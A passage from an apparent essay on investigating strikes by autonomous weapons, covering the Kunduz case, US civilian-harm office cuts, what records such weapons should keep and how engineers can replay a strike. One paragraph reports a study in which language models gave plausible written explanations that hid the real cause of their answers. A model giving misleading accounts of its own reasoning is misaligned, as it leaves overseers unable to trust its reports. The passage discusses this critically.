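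Governments sometimes pay without accepting liability. In 1996, after Iran sued over Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims but admitted no legal responsibility. The families had waited almost eight years, and they had a government willing to bring their case.

### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the most serious violations and to prosecute them or hand them over to another state. States must also suppress lesser violations. The treaties do not specify how to investigate, so practice varies widely. Some armed forces routinely assess the results of every strike. Others wait for a complaint and then decide whether it is credible enough to pursue.

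In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss law institute, published guidelines on investigating violations of the laws of war. As Bo and colleagues summarise them, investigations should be independent, impartial, prompt and effective, and should use all feasible means to establish the facts. Commanders at the scene may have to preserve evidence, and armies should keep records during operations so that somebody can examine them later. The guidelines also allow for cases where collecting evidence at the site may not be feasible because fighting continues around it.

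They also distinguish criminal investigations from administrative ones, which can examine systemic failures and lesser violations. After an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, an administrative inquiry may be more useful than a criminal one because investigators don't first need a suspect to examine why the training pictures contained so few tractors. Some armed forces also conduct safety investigations into technical failures, much as civil aviation authorities do after a crash.

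#### The Kunduz air strike

The European Court of Human Rights considered how demanding this duty is in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021). On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which then got stuck at a river crossing. Early the next day, a German colonel ordered American aircraft to bomb them. Abdul Hanan lost two sons, aged 8 and 12. According to Rights and Security International's *Case of Hanan v. Germany (Application no. 4871/16)* (2021), estimates of the dead range from 14 to 142, including 14 to 113 civilians.

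German federal prosecutors closed their case in April 2010. They concluded that the colonel had believed only insurgents were near the tankers, because an informant had repeatedly said so. Hanan complained that the investigation was inadequate.

The judges rejected Germany's argument that the complaint fell outside the Court's jurisdiction, citing "special features" of the case. Germany had exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops in Afghanistan, and both the laws of war and German law obliged it to investigate. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany* adds that most European states that took part in military deployments had a similar duty under their own law, so the ruling may affect them too.

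Hanan nevertheless lost. The European Court of Human Rights found that German prosecutors had established the facts in a "thorough and reliable manner". Radio recordings between the command post and the pilots, and infrared pictures from the aircraft, supported the colonel's account of what he had believed. The judges accepted that prosecutors did not need to determine exactly how many people had died or who they were, because the colonel's guilt did not depend on it. *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, criticises the finding that Germany had met its duty as unconvincing.

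The judgment makes it harder for a European state to refuse to investigate, but it accepts an inquiry that concentrates on one man's state of mind. Such an inquiry would reveal very little about the tractor, because prosecutors could confirm within a day that the officer had expected no civilians in the valley and close the case without opening the drone's records. Investigators who followed *McCann*, where the Court examined how the authorities had planned the operation, would look at the tests, the threshold and the choice of the valley. The UN draft text will not fill this gap, since its chair cut the paragraph on investigations in September 2026.

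### The American offices that investigate civilian harm

Investigations also need staff. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce, record and respond to civilian harm, and ProPublica reports that around 200 people worked on it. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress also required by law. *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan, March 2025) reported that staff at the related policy office had learned that both their office and the centre would close.

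The centre still exists, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. At Central Command, a team of ten has shrunk to one person.

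The Pentagon's internal watchdog, DoD OIG (2026), found that the department may be failing to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Army was building a database to hold civilian harm reports in a standard form, due to begin operating on 1 October 2025, but stopped funding it. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already delayed the department's civilian harm plan before 2025, so the cuts do not explain every shortcoming. The watchdog recommended a plan to ensure compliance with the law, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that one was needed.

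The centre has developed an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians in an area. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce these analyses by 97 per cent. The assistant could help planners avoid hitting a school, but it is not a means of establishing the cause of such a strike afterwards.

In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions used against Iran, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. By July, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official figure for 2025, which leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.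 Airwars counted reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in that year's campaign in Yemen alone. The Pentagon and Airwars use different methods, so the gap does not prove that either count is wrong, but a working database would make it easier to find out.

In August 2026 it was reported that the Pentagon was considering reversing some of the cuts, and that the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 had all wanted to keep the programme (Rose and Allam 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). A month later the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the group that met there (Allam and Rose 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

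### What an autonomous weapon has to record

Even a well-staffed office can review an autonomous weapon's use of force only if the weapon and the people around it leave adequate records. To reconstruct the strike on the tractor, investigators would need more than a video of the explosion.

| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data from before the detection until after the impact | What was there, and what the weapon could have detected |
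| The exact software version, including any trained model or signature library | Whether this was the weapon that testers and lawyers had approved |
| The target profile, firing threshold, and limits on area, time and strikes | Whether the strike stayed within its limits, and who had set them |
| Everything the weapon detected and how it scored each object, including those it rejected | How close the decision was |
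| Human commands, and what each person's screen displayed | What people knew, approved or overlooked |
| Timings from synchronised clocks, and the state of the radio link | Whether anyone could have stopped the strike |
| Sensor faults, damage and jamming | Whether a malfunction or the enemy contributed |

Keeping these records is harder in war than in a laboratory. Twenty minutes of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 750 megabytes, which is easy to store but slow to send over a poor radio link. A loitering munition may destroy its memory when it hits the target. The settings, scores and timings might take up only a few kilobytes, so the weapon could send them in a short burst before impact, unless the enemy was jamming the link. Jamming can also prevent a person from supervising the weapon, so records are most likely to be missing for the strikes that nobody could supervise.

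#### Replaying the strike

If a drone's software classifies a tractor as a tank and the records appear complete, engineers can rerun the software on the same sensor data with the same settings. If it makes the same mistake, the records probably include whatever produced the decision. If it does not, something is missing from the records or the software's output depends partly on chance, such as the order in which its processors finished their work.

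Engineers can then change one thing at a time. Suppose the drone scored the tractor 0.91 and its threshold was 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would have spared the family, but the replay might show that the drone would also have ignored a real tank that scored 0.93. Investigators could ask whether the person who chose 0.90 had considered this trade-off. If removing the pipes from the picture lowers the score to 0.20, the pipes were crucial to the mistake.

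They could also make 1,000 versions of the scene with slightly different light, dust and angle. If the drone would fire in 940 of them, it has a systematic problem with tractors that carry pipes, and proper testing on farmland should have revealed it. If it would fire in only 12, the strike was closer to a freak accident. The result helps show what a reasonable commander or tester could have foreseen.

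A replay is less reliable when the change being tested would have made the drone move differently. If a higher threshold would have made it circle for a second look, engineers have to simulate the pictures its camera would have recorded. Replaying a swarm's actions requires matching records from every machine in it. For a weapon that keeps learning, engineers need the model exactly as it was when the weapon fired. No replay can settle whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

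#### Explanations produced afterwards

A manufacturer might offer an explanation instead of a replay. For an image recogniser, this is often a heat map of the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several widely used methods of making such maps. They replaced a trained model's internal values with random ones, and some methods still produced nearly the same map, so those maps could not have explained what the model had learned.

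Written explanations can also be misleading. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong, and produced plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, if a decision-support system proposed a building as a target, its explanation might make a reasonable case for the strike without giving the actual cause of the proposal.

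Investigators should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis. If the heat map highlights the pipes, they can remove the pipes and run the software again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Investigators can run this test without understanding the whole model, but they need access to the model and the original data.

### Machine records and soldiers' memories

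Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that automated records make review easier. Bo and colleagues quote a British statement that accountability "might even be improved" if automated recording provides better evidence, and the United States has made a similar argument. The *Vincennes* case supports this argument, because without the ship's recordings investigators might have believed the crew's mistaken memory that the aircraft was descending.

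People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. Soldiers may forget, protect their comrades or sincerely believe a reason they constructed afterwards, so it would be unfair to reject a machine's explanation merely because it may be unreliable. Engineers can also replay a machine's decision as often as they like and change one fact at a time, which nobody can do with a decision that a soldier made in fear.

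But the *Vincennes* recordings helped because investigators could compare them with what people said they had seen and believed. In the Kunduz case, recordings also helped prosecutors check the colonel's account. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, investigators may have excellent recordings of the scene but no human account of the decision to compare them with. If the weapon uses a learned model, they can find out what the model detected and how it scored it, but only partly why.

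Recordings can also lead reviewers to judge with hindsight. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general later found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, but only to someone looking for one. He concluded that nobody had broken the law. A reviewer can pause and enlarge a picture that a crew saw for a moment, and should make allowance for that. Software processes every frame, so a weapon's designers deserve less allowance if their software missed a child who was visible two minutes before a strike.

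Secrecy is a more serious obstacle than memory or hindsight. The records belong to the state that used the weapon, and the model may also be a company's trade secret. Foreign investigators usually depend on that state's cooperation unless the UN Security Council has ordered it to help. The state might release a recording that supports its account and withhold one that does not. It could reduce suspicion by giving an independent body a digital fingerprint of the records straight after a strike. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the files, would keep their contents secret but later show whether anyone had altered them. It would not show whether the state had left some files out.

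A machine's use of force may be easier to review than a soldier's if the weapon has fixed thresholds and complete records, and an investigator has access to those records. The advantage shrinks if the weapon uses a learned model, although replays can recover some of it, and largely disappears if the records are missing or secret. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, where people approved the target. This suggests that a government's willingness to disclose may matter more than the kind of weapon it used.

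### What to report to the Security Council

Article 51 does not specify what a state must include in its report to the Security Council, and governments often send only a short letter. A letter saying that the state had responded to an attack would not help the Council much if a machine had both detected the attack and fired the response. To let other governments assess the claim, the report would need to cover:

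- the armed attack, including when it happened, who was responsible and what evidence exists apart from the weapon's own output;
- the part the machine played, including whether it selected the targets, who activated it and when, and what limits they set;
- why force was necessary, including what else the state tried and whether anyone could have paused the machine to issue a warning;
- what the weapon hit, including any civilians or mistaken targets;
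- whether any autonomous weapons remain active, and what will make them stop.

Existing law does not clearly require this much detail, but a state that may later have to prove an armed attack, as the United States had to in *Oil Platforms*, has good reason to preserve the evidence from the start. The state could describe how the weapon was used without publishing its source code or exact thresholds, which would help an enemy deceive the weapon.

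Reports issued quickly can be wrong. On the day the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, American officials wrongly said that the aircraft had been descending and had been outside its air corridor. A first report should therefore separate what instruments recorded from what officials infer. It should not present the machine's classification as fact, because that would repeat any error in it. The state should correct the report once engineers have replayed the engagement.

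### What review cannot do for the dead

The family on the tractor had no chance to object before the drone fired, and no later finding can give them one. Review after the event works fairly well for a tax bill or a fine because an official can return the money. Reviewing a killing is most useful for protecting other people. If engineers find that the drone mistakes pipes for gun barrels, they can correct every copy of the software, a wider correction than a court can make by convicting one soldier. But an investigation may last months, and the same fault may kill more people if the army keeps using the drone in that time, so the army would have to suspend it or confine it to places without farms.

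Surviving relatives may want an explanation, an apology, compensation or a trial, and a review may give them none of these. After the Kunduz airstrike, German courts rejected claims for compensation, and families had to rely on voluntary payments from the government. In *From Promise to Peril*, Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue that the American cuts have left victims without access to repair and amends. A family in a remote valley may not even know which country sent the drone unless that country has kept a record and is willing to tell them.
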